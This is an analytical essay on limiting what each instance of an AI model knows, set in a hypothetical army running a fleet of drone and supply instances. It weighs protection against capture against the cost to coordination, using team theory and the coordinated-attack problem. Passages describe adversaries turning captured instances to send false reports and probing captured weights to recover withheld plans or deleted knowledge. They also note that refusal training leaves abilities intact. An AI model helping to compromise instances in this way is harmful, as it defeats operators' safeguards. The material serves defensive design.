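# Limiting what each AI instance knows: protection against capture and its cost in coordination

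## What the instances of one model share, and what an adversary gains by capturing one

Compartmentalization means dividing information among the members of an organization so that each holds only part of it. Armies, intelligence services and underground movements do this because they expect some members to be captured, and a prisoner can reveal only what he knows. However, people who hold different information find it harder to act together. Operators who run many copies of one AI model at once face a similar choice. The copies start out alike, which is a common reason to expect them to coordinate better than people do. But an operator who fears that an enemy will seize one copy has a reason to give them different information.

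### Model, weights, context, instance, fleet

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Developers set the weights during training, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The program reads an input, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the input and starts again. When developers connect this loop to tools, so that it can search files, send messages or steer a vehicle, the system is called an agent.

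An instance's input is its context, which *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's maker Anthropic, defines as the set of tokens a model receives when it produces output. The context includes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tool descriptions, outside data and the message history. Notes that an agent has saved to a file enter the context when the program loads them again. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect called "context rot", so even an operator with no secrets to keep would avoid giving every instance all the available information.

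An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, and a fleet is many instances of the same model working towards a common objective. The weights $w$ and the context $c_i$ of instance $i$ together determine the probabilities of what it does next. Two instances with the same weights and context can still act differently, because the program usually draws each token at random from those probabilities. For the purposes of secrecy, an instance "knows" something when the information is in its weights or context and someone can get it out.

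The rest of this discussion uses a hypothetical army that runs a hundred instances of one model during a campaign. Instances 1 to 60 each direct a flight of reconnaissance drones, and instances 61 to 100 each direct a column of supply vehicles. Each instance runs on a computer in a vehicle near the machines it directs, so it can keep working when the radio link to headquarters fails. Each computer stores a full copy of the model's weights. Instance 12 watches a river crossing, and instance 70 has to bring fuel over it at night.

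In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite a commercial system, Kimi K2.5, whose makers advertise swarms of up to 100 sub-agents, meaning helpers that a main agent starts and directs. They want to know which AI the law should hold to account when a swarm does harm, and they find no easy answer even to whether an agent and the seventeen copies it has started are one agent or eighteen. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) similarly reports six ways to define an AI "self", including as the weights, the instance or the collective. We don't need to settle this question to deal with capture, because an enemy who overruns a vehicle gets one instance and its context, and what he can read there is the same whether or not that instance is part of a larger self.

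### Three kinds of uniformity

Calling the copies in a fleet identical is ambiguous, because they can share weights, instructions or context. The same ambiguity appears in what Arbel and colleagues call the copying problem, where whoever copies an agent has to choose whether to copy only the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. Instructions are strictly part of the context, so the context of instance $i$ can be split into $c_i = (s_i, h_i)$, where $s_i$ is the instructions and $h_i$ is everything else (messages, memory files, observations). A fleet has uniform weights if $w$ is the same for every instance, uniform instructions if $s_i$ is, and uniform context if $h_i$ is. A fleet can have any one of these without the other two.

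Suppose first that all hundred computers hold the same weights, but headquarters has given the drone instances orders about observation and the supply instances orders about convoys, and each instance sees only what its own machines report. Instance 12 has watched enemy engineers mine the crossing, while instance 70 still believes it is open. They have the same weights but contradictory beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one AI mind from another, raises this possibility for simultaneous instances with the same persona. Identical weights guarantee that instances respond to a given input in the same way, but not that they receive the same input.

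Now suppose that headquarters writes one set of standing orders for everybody, then installs a newer version of the model on the forty supply computers and leaves the drone computers alone. The instructions are the same, while the weights differ and so do the observations. Something close to this is already an ordinary configuration in commercial software. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in which a lead instance starts several teammates. Every teammate loads the same file of project instructions. The user can nevertheless choose a different model for each, and the lead's conversation does not carry over to any of them. (Sameness of instructions is also a choice: Anthropic has two of the tool's built-in helpers start without the project file, to keep their research fast and cheap.)

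In the remaining case, the instances share only their context. Headquarters relays every sighting and movement to all hundred instances, so each has the complete log. The drone instances have orders to keep radio silence near enemy aircraft, the supply instances have orders to report their position every ten minutes, and the two groups run on different versions of the model. In this case instance 70 has the news about the mines, but whether it waits, turns back or looks for a ford depends on its own orders and weights, and instance 12 may not be able to predict what it will do.

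A fleet can also briefly have all three kinds of uniformity at once. *Fork Subagent Design*, a document from the developers of the Qwen models, describes a "fork", a copy that inherits its parent's conversation history, system prompt and tool definitions. Two forks of one parent differ at first only in the line that assigns their tasks. They begin to diverge when one observes something the other does not.

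The three kinds of uniformity therefore differ in what it takes to maintain them. Instances keep the same weights until somebody changes the model, and the same instructions until somebody rewrites them. Their contexts diverge unless they communicate constantly. Developers often allow this on purpose. Anthropic, for example, describes sub-agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Coordination depends on the shared context, which is the part that all instances hold and know the others hold.

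### Capture and its two harms

An adversary captures an instance when he gains the power to read its contents or control what it does. He may seize the computer it runs on or break into it over a network. In the example, enemy troops ambush the vehicle carrying instance 12 and take the computer intact.

A human prisoner can keep silent, lie or forget, but an instance's context is stored text, and its captors can read it unless the machine erases or encrypts it in time. They find the drones' flight plans, the sightings of recent days, the orders and every message that instance 12 has received. The damage to the army depends on which kind of uniformity it has maintained. If each instance holds only its own observations, the enemy learns about one flight of drones. If every instance holds the complete log, capturing one vehicle reveals the routes of all forty supply columns, and capturing a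 second adds almost nothing. The enemy also obtains the weights, because an instance that runs on its own machine needs them there.

The context usually describes the organization as well. In a Claude Code team, each teammate can read a file with the names and identifiers of all the others, and can message any of them by name. This design is sensible for programmers, who have no reason to fear that an enemy will capture one of their helpers. In the example, it would let the captors of instance 12 learn who else is in the fleet and how to reach them.

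The adversary can also keep a captured instance running in the fleet and make it work for him, which makes it a turned instance. He can put false observations or altered orders into its context and let it act on them, or bypass it and write messages himself from its address. If instance 12 has been turned and instance 70 asks it whether a crossing is clear, instance 70 may get a false yes on the usual channel and in the usual style. Other instances may then store the report and pass it on without instance 12's name. Meanwhile, the turned instance keeps receiving the fleet's messages, so information keeps leaking until someone notices.

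An enemy can also deceive an instance without capturing it. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes a test in which a few strips of tape made a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour sign. Painted decoys at the river would similarly corrupt one input, but the instance would still report honestly what its cameras recorded. A turned instance is worse for the fleet, because the adversary can invent any report and send it under a name the others trust.

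Developers have begun to treat messages between instances with some suspicion. Claude Code labels these messages for the recipient as coming from another instance, not the user. In one mode of the tool, a separate classifier reviews each message before delivery and treats any claim of user approval relayed by another agent as untrusted input. This mainly guards against false authority. If the turned instance 12 claimed that headquarters had authorized an attack, a rule like this would stop the claim from counting as authorization. A false sighting is harder to handle because it claims no authority. Instance 12's job is to report what the drones see, and the fleet cannot use its drones if it believes none of the reports.

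### Friction

The Prussian officer and theorist Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) used the word "friction" for the small hindrances that add up when an army tries to act. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote in *On War*, an unfinished work that his widow published after his death. His example is a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before nightfall, which is easy on a good road. At the next station he finds no fresh horses, then he meets hills and bad roads, and in the end he is glad to reach any lodging at all. For Clausewitz, friction is what separates real war from war on paper. Some of it comes from outside the army, as when fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment. Some comes from the army itself, because a battalion that looks like a single unit on paper is made up of individual men, and even the least important of them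 can cause a delay.

Clausewitz used the word in two senses, which has confused readers since. At the end of his first book, Clausewitz lists danger, bodily effort, information and friction as the elements that make war a resistant medium, and then gathers all four under the name of "general friction". Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, sorted this out by separating eight sources of general friction:

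1. danger
2. physical exertion
3. uncertain and imperfect information
4. resistance within one's own forces
5. chance
6. physical and political limits on the use of force
7. the unpredictability of the enemy's responses
8. a mismatch between the ends of a war and its means

The fourth is friction in the narrow sense. Watts follows the historian Peter Paret, who interprets it as the impediments that the thousands of individuals in an army create.

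For a fleet, organizational friction has roughly this narrow sense, meaning the delay, error and misunderstanding that arise when many members must act as one. It also includes the part of Watts's third source that concerns one's own side, since a commander can be as unsure of his own units' positions as of the enemy's. If mist over the river hides the mines from instance 12's drones, that is general friction, and no arrangement among the instances would have prevented it. The friction is organizational if instance 12 sees the mines but its warning reaches instance 70 an hour late, or if instance 70 thinks the warning refers to another crossing.

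Writers on war disagree about how much friction AI will remove. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, argues that a superintelligent system would in theory face "almost no friction", though he grants that perfect knowledge is impossible in practice. Hughes expects AI to increase the fog of war, partly because networked machines compound one another's uncertainties and partly because they can be deceived. Neither considers a fleet whose operator withholds information from its members.

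If headquarters limits what each instance knows, an enemy who captures one can extract less information. The limits may also reduce the damage a turned instance can do, since an adversary who does not know the fleet's plans will find it harder to invent reports that fit them. However, the other instances will also have less information to check those reports against. The fleet loses some of its shared context, leaving its members with only the same weights and whatever instructions they still have in common. This raises the question of whether, and how far, such a fleet falls back into the organizational friction of human institutions.

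## Why shared context makes identical copies easy to coordinate

When an operator withholds information from a fleet, the copies lose more coordination if it came mostly from information they shared than if it came mostly from their weights.

### The case for the copies

Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company in which AIs do every job, from engineer to chief executive. His example is a future Google run by copies of an AI modelled on its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself and learns about the company through filtered reports. Copies of "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone who acts for another person has aims of his own. Patel expects no such problem between the firm and its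 AI employees, because the copies would all pursue the company's profit and have the original's judgment. However, he expects the problem to worsen between the AIs and the shareholders, because the AIs would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing.

The central AI in this firm, "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they have learned. People have to put their thoughts into words, which listeners must then interpret. Patel expects copies to directly exchange latent representations instead, the long lists of numbers that the layers of a neural network pass to one another. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He then applies the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because some work is cheaper to organize internally than to arrange on the market. By that theory, companies should grow much larger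 if internal communication becomes nearly free.

Patel is 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he is writing about future models, descended from today's, that can do almost anything a person can. He also suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because having to compress a message can turn information into insight.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that a group of identical programs with the same goal would avoid the inefficiencies of human groups, whose members never have quite the same purposes. He also suggested that the copies could periodically synchronize their databases, so that each would have what any of them had recently learned. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that, among software emulations of human brains, evolutionary pressures would favour groups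 of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Compartmentalized copies could still share a goal, but they could not regularly synchronize everything they learn.

Economists have a more formal argument that AI favours central coordination. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning on the grounds that the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and nobody can gather it in one mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into data that people can send to headquarters and by increasing the amount of data headquarters can process.

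Their model has a headquarters and $N$ local managers, each with an asset such as a café. A multiplier $\lambda$ measures how much more an investment yields when headquarters directs several assets together. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the yield that a manager could obtain without headquarters, and $\bar K$ is the number of assets that headquarters can process. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more in total whenever

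$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With a hundred managers and $\alpha = 0.2$, a headquarters that can process ten assets meets this condition only if $\lambda$ is above about 12. If it can process all hundred, the threshold falls to about 1.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better at lower values. A central hub also needs fewer connections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count a hundred links if a hundred units each connect to a hub, and 9,900 if they connect directly to one another.

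All this depends on being able to transfer the information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also prove that if a manager's local knowledge cannot be transferred, and his asset is useless without it, total value is higher when he owns the asset. The proof relies on his incentive to invest effort, which a copy with the same goal as headquarters might not need. Still, an operator who forbids instance 12 to pass on what it has seen makes that knowledge untransferable, and so gives up one of the two changes that made central coordination easier. Unreliable communication links can have the same effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name combat drones as a case where local control may be better, because a distant controller may respond too late.

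### One goal, different information

Economists have a theory for groups whose members want the same thing but know different things. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed studying organizations step by step, starting with an especially simple kind he called a team. Its members have common interests and beliefs, but each makes different decisions and may base them on different information. Mahajan and Yüksel's *Team Decision Theory* contrasts teams with games, where the players' goals may conflict. Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the standard book on the subject, examines how best to provide information and allocate it among the members.

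The theory leaves out much of what goes wrong in human organizations. Groves, an economist who wrote about team incentives, pointed out that employees may pursue goals quite different from the organization's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor them. Thomas Marschak's *Organization Structure* (2006) compares the selfless members of a team to well-programmed robots. If Patel and Bostrom are right about common goals, a fleet of copies fits the theory better than most groups of people do. The theory then sets an upper limit on what the fleet can achieve with a given division of information.

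Arrow (1982) states the general problem in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*. The members of a team don't know some facts in advance, but they know how probable each possibility is. Each member then learns some of the facts and makes a decision based only on those. The team must choose all the members' decision rules together, beforehand, to get the best expected result.

Let $\theta$ be the state of the world, $x_i$ what member $i$ observes, and $u(a_1,\dots,a_n,\theta)$ the value of the result when the members take decisions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. A rule $\delta_i$ assigns a decision to each possible observation. The best a team can do with divided information is

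$$V_{\text{divided}} = \max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \mathbb{E}\big[u(\delta_1(x_1),\dots,\delta_n(x_n),\theta)\big].$$

If every member sees the whole list of observations $x = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the best is

$$V_{\text{pooled}} = \max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n} \mathbb{E}\big[u(\gamma_1(x),\dots,\gamma_n(x),\theta)\big].$$

The coordination cost is $L = V_{\text{pooled}} - V_{\text{divided}}$. It is never negative, because members who have all the observations can ignore the extra ones and follow the rules they would use if the observations were divided. It is zero when nobody's best decision depends on what the others have seen. The definition leaves out the expense of pooling, which Arrow says should be weighed against the gain. For a fleet in a war, that expense includes what an enemy can read in a captured instance. The definition also assumes that the members find the best rules. Real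 models may not, so their measured losses can be larger than $L$.

In Arrow's example, making a unit of a product takes one unit of every resource. Each manager knows only his own stock, and whatever he does not contribute is worth less elsewhere. To adapt this to supply columns, suppose that instance 70 carries fuel and instance 71 carries ammunition. A tonne of fuel and a tonne of ammunition delivered together are worth 1 to the troops at the front, and a tonne of either kept back for local use is worth ¼. Each stock is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 tonnes.

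If both instances know both stocks, each delivers an amount equal to the smaller one, and the average result is 41.7. If each knows only its own, Arrow proves that the best rule is a common ceiling $c$, with each manager delivering his whole stock up to $c$ and keeping the rest. The ceiling satisfies

$$\prod_i P_i(c) = \sum_i w_i P_i(c),$$

where $P_i(c)$ is the probability that stock $i$ is greater than $c$ and $w_i$ is the value of a tonne kept back. Here the equation becomes $(1-c/100)^2 = \tfrac12(1-c/100)$, which gives a ceiling of 50 tonnes and an average result of 35.4. Delivering everything would average 33.3, and keeping everything 25. The coordination cost is therefore about 6.3, or 15% of what the instances achieve with pooled information.

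If both instances know the probabilities, each can work out the ceiling without a message. But they need a message to learn that instance 71 has only eight tonnes tonight, in which case instance 70 should also deliver eight.

A team can also pool only some of its information. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies an arrangement in which a central manager allocates resources using full information, while each local manager decides using only local information. In Arrow's example, the managers can send the centre a rough signal about their stocks, and the centre sends back a revised ceiling. More informative signals raise the expected result. If the managers report their stocks exactly, the team does as well as it would with complete information, although each manager receives only one number. He can still infer something about the others' stocks from that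 number, and the centre now knows everything.

### Two copies and two bits

A smaller example separates what the weights contribute from what the context contributes. Two copies of one model run on separate machines. Each sees one random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both must say whether the two bits differ. They succeed only if both are right.

If each copy guesses at random, each is right half the time, and both are right ¼ of the time. If both instead follow the convention "always say no", meaning that the bits do not differ, both are right whenever the bits are equal, which is ½ of the time. No rule does better without communication. A copy that sees only its own bit finds the other bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any answer it gives is right with probability ½, and both copies cannot be right more often than one is. If each copy sends its bit to the other, both are always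 right. The coordination cost is thus $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and exchanging one bit each removes it. A message in only one direction would not help, because the copy that received nothing would still be right only half the time.

With the convention, the two copies are right on the same occasions, though each is still right only half the time. Both also need to choose the same convention, since "always say yes" would work equally well. Two strangers might each realize that a fixed answer is best and then toss a coin to choose between yes and no, which brings the chance that both are right back to ¼. Two copies with the same weights and the same task description would tend to settle on the same answer.

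The convention can still fail if the program draws tokens at random, because the two machines may then give different answers. If each copy independently says "no" with probability 0.9 and "yes" otherwise, their answers agree 82% of the time and both are right 41% of the time. The copies also see different bits, and the convention fails if either lets its bit influence its answer. For example, if each repeats its own bit, they are both right only when both bits are 0.

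Copies can get shared conventions from their weights, from their instructions, or from a conversation they had in common before they separated. A reader's comment on the essay *AGIs as collectives* ranks pairs of AI copies by how much they share, from bitwise identical copies, to copies that branched from the same earlier memory, to copies with the same network but no shared memory. Copies in the last group have only the conventions they can derive from their weights and the task.

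A convention becomes more valuable with more copies. Suppose each of a hundred copies sees one random bit, and all must say whether the number of 1s is odd. If they guess independently, they are all right with probability $2^{-100}$, but if they all follow the convention "always say no", they are all right half the time. They can't do better than ½ if even one copy keeps its bit to itself, because the other ninety-nine can only guess at chance. This task is unusually harsh because one missing bit makes all the others useless. The supply columns lost 15% because they lacked each other's information, and on many tasks the loss would be smaller.

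Identical weights therefore give copies shared conventions, but not the facts they are missing. Exchanging internal states directly would not change this, because one copy must still send the information to the other. Shared conventions help when copies need to act alike, but when they need to spread out, copies that make the same choice can collide.

### Common knowledge and the attack at dawn

In the two-bit task, each copy only needs to learn the other's bit. Some joint actions require more, because each party must also be sure of what the other knows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) sorts the ways a group of computers can know a fact into a hierarchy. Suppose that instance 12 knows the northern crossing is mined, instance 13 knows the southern one is flooded, and there is no third crossing. Neither instance knows that the river is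 closed, but someone with both reports would. This is called distributed knowledge. At the next level some member knows the fact, then everyone knows it, then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the fact is known at every one of these levels, it is common knowledge.

Higher levels of knowledge, such as knowing that others know a fact, can change what people do. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, children with muddy foreheads can see one another's mud but not their own. Suppose there are two children, both muddy. If their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that she is muddy, both keep saying no. But if he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both say no to his first question and yes to his second. Each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have said yes the first time. Both could already see that someone was muddy,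 but the announcement taught each of them that the other knew it too. Telling each child separately in secret would not have helped.

Headquarters could send an identical log to all hundred instances without telling them that everyone has received it. Each instance would then have the facts but couldn't rely on the others having them, like children whose father whispers the same thing to each of them separately. Halpern and Moses also describe the opposite case, in which several processors base their knowledge on one shared memory. All the levels of group knowledge are then the same, so whatever any processor knows is common knowledge. This is close to Patel's picture of a firm that works like a single mind. To reach it, a fleet would need a memory that every instance can always read.

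Without such a memory, even a simple plan can be hard to coordinate. Two divisions of an army are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives. A does not know this, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to confirm it. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but no finite number of messages adds every level.

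A short proof shows that no exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose some plan works, and consider the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. If it needs any, the sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, so the receiver must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the supposition that the plan used the fewest. The only remaining possibility is a plan with no messages, and without messages the generals have no plan to attack. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if communication is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages. They also prove that generals who attack under a correct plan must have common knowledge that they are attacking.

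The same result holds if the generals are two copies of one model. Halpern and Moses already assume that both generals follow fixed rules agreed in advance, so each can work out what the other would do after receiving any given message. Identical weights would give two copies much the same ability to predict each other, but neither copy could tell from the weights whether the messenger got through.

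However, the theorem is about certainty. If A sends ten messengers and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving, the chance that none gets through is 1/1024, and a general who accepts that risk can attack. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can attain, such as a form that corresponds to agents acting within a fixed time of one another.

The copies can also agree beforehand. In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern notes that the coordinated attack problem assumes generals with no initial plan to attack. Halpern and Moses mention knowledge that a computer has by being part of a system, such as information someone put into it before it joined. They add that if all the computers can read one clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Two instances whose standing orders say "attack at six on Friday"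 can therefore attack together without exchanging a message. But if instance 12 sees at four that morning that the enemy has mined the valley, the orders don't help, because a warning has to reach both attackers and neither can be certain that the other has received it.

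## What can be withheld from one copy of a model

A captor gets both the context and the weights of an instance, so a compartment has to limit one or the other. An operator controls most of what enters the context. The weights are harder to divide, because an instance that lacks some of them is no longer an identical copy.

Suppose the river in the example has four bridges, and headquarters will send all forty supply columns over one of them. Instance 40, which directs drones, has orders to guard the second bridge by watching it and reporting anyone who comes near. Headquarters tells it nothing else, and the enemy then captures it.

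### What an operator can divide

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the points where developers can separate an agent from its surroundings, including user inputs, tools and messages from other agents. It mostly covers ways to keep out hostile instructions, but an operator can use several of the same points to limit what an instance knows.

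| What the operator divides | What a captor gains if the instance has it | What the instance cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | The purpose of the task and its place in the plan | Adapt when the order no longer serves its purpose |
| Memory files | A record of earlier days | Compare today's events with last week's |
| Messages | Other instances' reports, names and positions | Warn the others, or check a report with them |
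| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Whatever the credentials open | Look up a fact when it turns out to need one |
| Tools | The power to act through them | Act without asking another instance |

The order "guard the second bridge until the fuel has crossed on Friday" reveals the cargo, the route and the day, while "guard the second bridge until relieved" reveals only that the bridge matters to someone. The shorter order works until something unexpected happens. If enemy aircraft destroy the bridge on Thursday, an instance that knew about the fuel could move its drones to the next-best crossing. Instance 40, which has only the shorter order, has to ask headquarters, and if the radio link is down it may keep guarding the destroyed bridge.

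Memory files grow, so capturing an instance that has run for a month reveals more than capturing one that started this morning. Headquarters can erase old notes, but then instance 40 won't notice that the same fishing boat has stopped under the bridge three nights in a row.

The sender and recipient each keep a copy of every message, and even an empty message shows that they are in contact. Messages that are harmless separately can also reveal more together. If instance 40 reports that the bridge is clear and headquarters tells instance 70 to start, an enemy who sees both messages can guess the plan. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that existing defences for agents' memory rely largely on filtering, cleaning and access control, without formal guarantees against leaks that build up as agents work in sequence.

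Credentials can undo the other limits. Keeping the fleet's log out of instance 40's context achieves little if the instance holds the password to it. But headquarters can cancel a password once it learns of the capture, while it cannot take back a log the enemy has already read. Withholding tools mainly limits the harm a turned instance can do. If instance 40 can call in artillery, so can whoever controls it. Withholding tools also protects some information, because a captor could learn what the fleet can do from the tool descriptions in the instance's context. Agent software can enforce many of these limits, so they need not depend on the instance's discretion.

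### What identical copies always have in common

Every identical copy of a model has everything the model learned in training, because that knowledge is in the weights. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving a model less information in its prompt does not remove what it already knows. Instance 40 has no orders about supply columns, but it knows what supply columns are, how much fuel a lorry carries and how armies usually cross rivers. It also has the model's planning habits, such as how it weighs a short exposed road against a long covered one.

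This gives the captor a way round the compartment. He can put a map of the river into the captured copy's context, ask which bridge it would choose if it were headquarters, then restart it from the same state a thousand times and count how often it picks each bridge. If headquarters planned the crossing with another copy of the same model, he is consulting the same planner. A captured officer could also guess his general's choice, but he is a different person from the general. The copy might refuse to answer, but that is a weak barrier against someone who holds the machine. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that training a model to refuse leaves the underlying ability intact.

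Let $z$ be the withheld fact, $w$ the weights and $e$ everything else the captor has, including the captured context and his own observations. His best single guess is right with probability

$$\max_z P(z \mid e, w).$$

A compartment can remove information from $e$ but not from $w$, so it protects a fact only to the extent that nobody can infer the fact from what remains.

Even by itself, instance 40's order can reveal which bridge the columns will use. The enemy begins with no idea which of the four it will be, so his chance of guessing right is ¼. If headquarters guards only the bridge it intends to use, the order to guard the second bridge tells him that the columns will cross there. Now suppose headquarters guards $g$ bridges, the real one and $g-1$ decoys picked at random, with one instance at each. If the enemy is equally likely to capture any of these instances, the bridge it was guarding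 is the real one with probability $1/g$. With one decoy, this probability is ½. Guarding all four bridges lowers it to ¼, the same as before the capture, but requires three extra flights of drones.

Suppose the enemy can also question the copy, which picks the second bridge in 60% of runs and each of the others equally often in the rest, and that headquarters' choice follows the same probabilities. If headquarters guards all four bridges, he learns nothing from the order, but he can still name the right bridge 60% of the time. If there is only one decoy and the captured copy was guarding the second bridge, he can be more certain. The chance that the second bridge is real and he captured its guard is $0.6 \times \tfrac12 = 0.3$. The chance that it is the decoy and he captured its guard is $0.4 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.07$. He can therefore be about 82% sure of the second bridge,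 although headquarters never mentioned a supply column to instance 40.

The 60% is an invented figure, and the argument is based on how the models work, not on an experiment. The captor's success would depend on how much of the decision follows from the map. If headquarters chose the third bridge because of an engineer's report that the captor hasn't seen, the copy would mislead him.

Headquarters could also choose the bridge by rolling a die. The captured copy can't predict the roll, so the enemy's chance is back to ¼ if all four bridges are guarded. But then headquarters uses the bridge it considers best only a quarter of the time, and it has to tell the supply instances the result because they can't predict the roll either. In general, the captor of any one copy can work out whatever identical copies can work out from their weights and an order they all have. The two copies in the earlier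 example could both settle on "always say no" without exchanging a message, but an enemy who captured either one could discover the convention by running it on the same task.

A secret that only some instances hold avoids this problem. If headquarters gives the forty supply instances the same random number in advance, they can use it to choose the same bridge without further messages. The captor of instance 40 learns nothing about the number because that instance doesn't have it, but the captor of instance 70, which does, learns it at once.

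### Giving copies different weights

If some of what a model learned in training is too dangerous to let an attacker capture, the operator can give some copies weights that lack it. Most research on this instead aims to let vetted users, such as virologists, use knowledge that AI companies would keep from the public. The direct way is to train a separate model for each group of users and leave restricted documents out of the training data for some of the models, which is expensive.

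Roland and colleagues get a similar effect from one training run. They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted field. Training text about virology passes through both the shared core of the network and the virology module. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. After training, the developers can delete the virology module, which removes most of the specialized knowledge.

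The measure of what a model still knows about a field is the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce equally good predictions of text in that field, so 1 means as good as the ordinary model. In a test on children's stories, with story topics as the fields, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it was allowed to keep, against 0.96 for separately trained models. On one deleted topic it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for a separate model that had never seen stories on that topic. Deleted topics score well above zero because a model that has learned ordinary English can predict much of any story. The gap between kept and deleted fields grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters.

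To simulate an adversary, Roland and colleagues then trained the reduced models on about half a million tokens from a deleted field. The modular model resisted this training about as well as a model that had never seen the field. A model that had learned the field and then been trained to forget it recovered most of that knowledge. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with much more data or computing power, even from models that never saw the field.

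An alternative is to freeze a shared model and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each field. Adapters did about as well as modules when used one at a time, but performance generally fell when several were switched on together, while modules could be combined freely. Modules also worked better when documents were badly sorted. When half the training data had no label, deleted fields scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with adapters or separately trained models (lower is better). An army would have reason to prefer modules if its instances need several specialities and its archives are badly sorted.

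*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets separate organizations each train a module on their own documents, starting from a common public model, and then combine the modules without sharing the documents. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its other results. An instance without any of the modules is less of a risk if captured, but it is also noticeably less capable. On two mathematics benchmarks, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5.

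Shi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover training documents from the weights. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as recovered if any continuation nearly matched the original. They recovered 0.7% from the full model and 1.6% from a single model trained further on the mathematics. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents but could still guess a few predictable ones. The test would miss content that the model reproduced in other words, which a captor could also use.

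Deleting a module leaves copies with visibly different weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give everyone the same file instead. About 5% of the weights can be rearranged, and a secret key specifies which ones to swap. The model works normally without the key and gains additional knowledge when the key is applied. In a test with 400 invented biographies, the keyed version recalled all of them perfectly, while the version without the key recalled none. An attacker with half the biographies could train the model on them and still learn nothing about the other half. Applying part of the key was useless until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

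This comes closer to what the army needs, because the tests assume an enemy who already has the weights. Every vehicle could carry the same file, and only the instances that need the secret would get the key. But El Feghali and colleagues tested only three kinds of attack, on models of at most 650 million parameters, and they offer no proof of security. They could also partly identify which weights the key moves, because training leaves traces in the weights' size. An instance that uses the secret knowledge is still exposed, because the key or the rearranged weights are on its machine. Secrets that change daily would still have to go into the context, since putting them in the weights takes a round of training.

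Some methods vary what a model will do for each user without protecting the weights. Rauba and colleagues split the network's weight matrices into ordered pieces and run a request with only the first few, which reduces what the model can compute. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) extends this to a separate setting for each user, but assumes that users can only send requests. A captor who had the weights could switch all the pieces back on. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) has a similar limit, because its keys control which adapter handles a request but not what the adapter has learned.

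Vanagas and colleagues show that two restrictions that each do little damage can badly impair the model when applied together, and no general bound limits the damage. Some of the suppression also shrank by half or more when they repeated their measurements on questions they had set aside, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that broad suppression harms fluency and reasoning even on subjects the user is allowed to ask about. Vanagas and colleagues assume that a group of users who pool their answers has whatever any member has. The same holds for an enemy who captures two instances with different modules.

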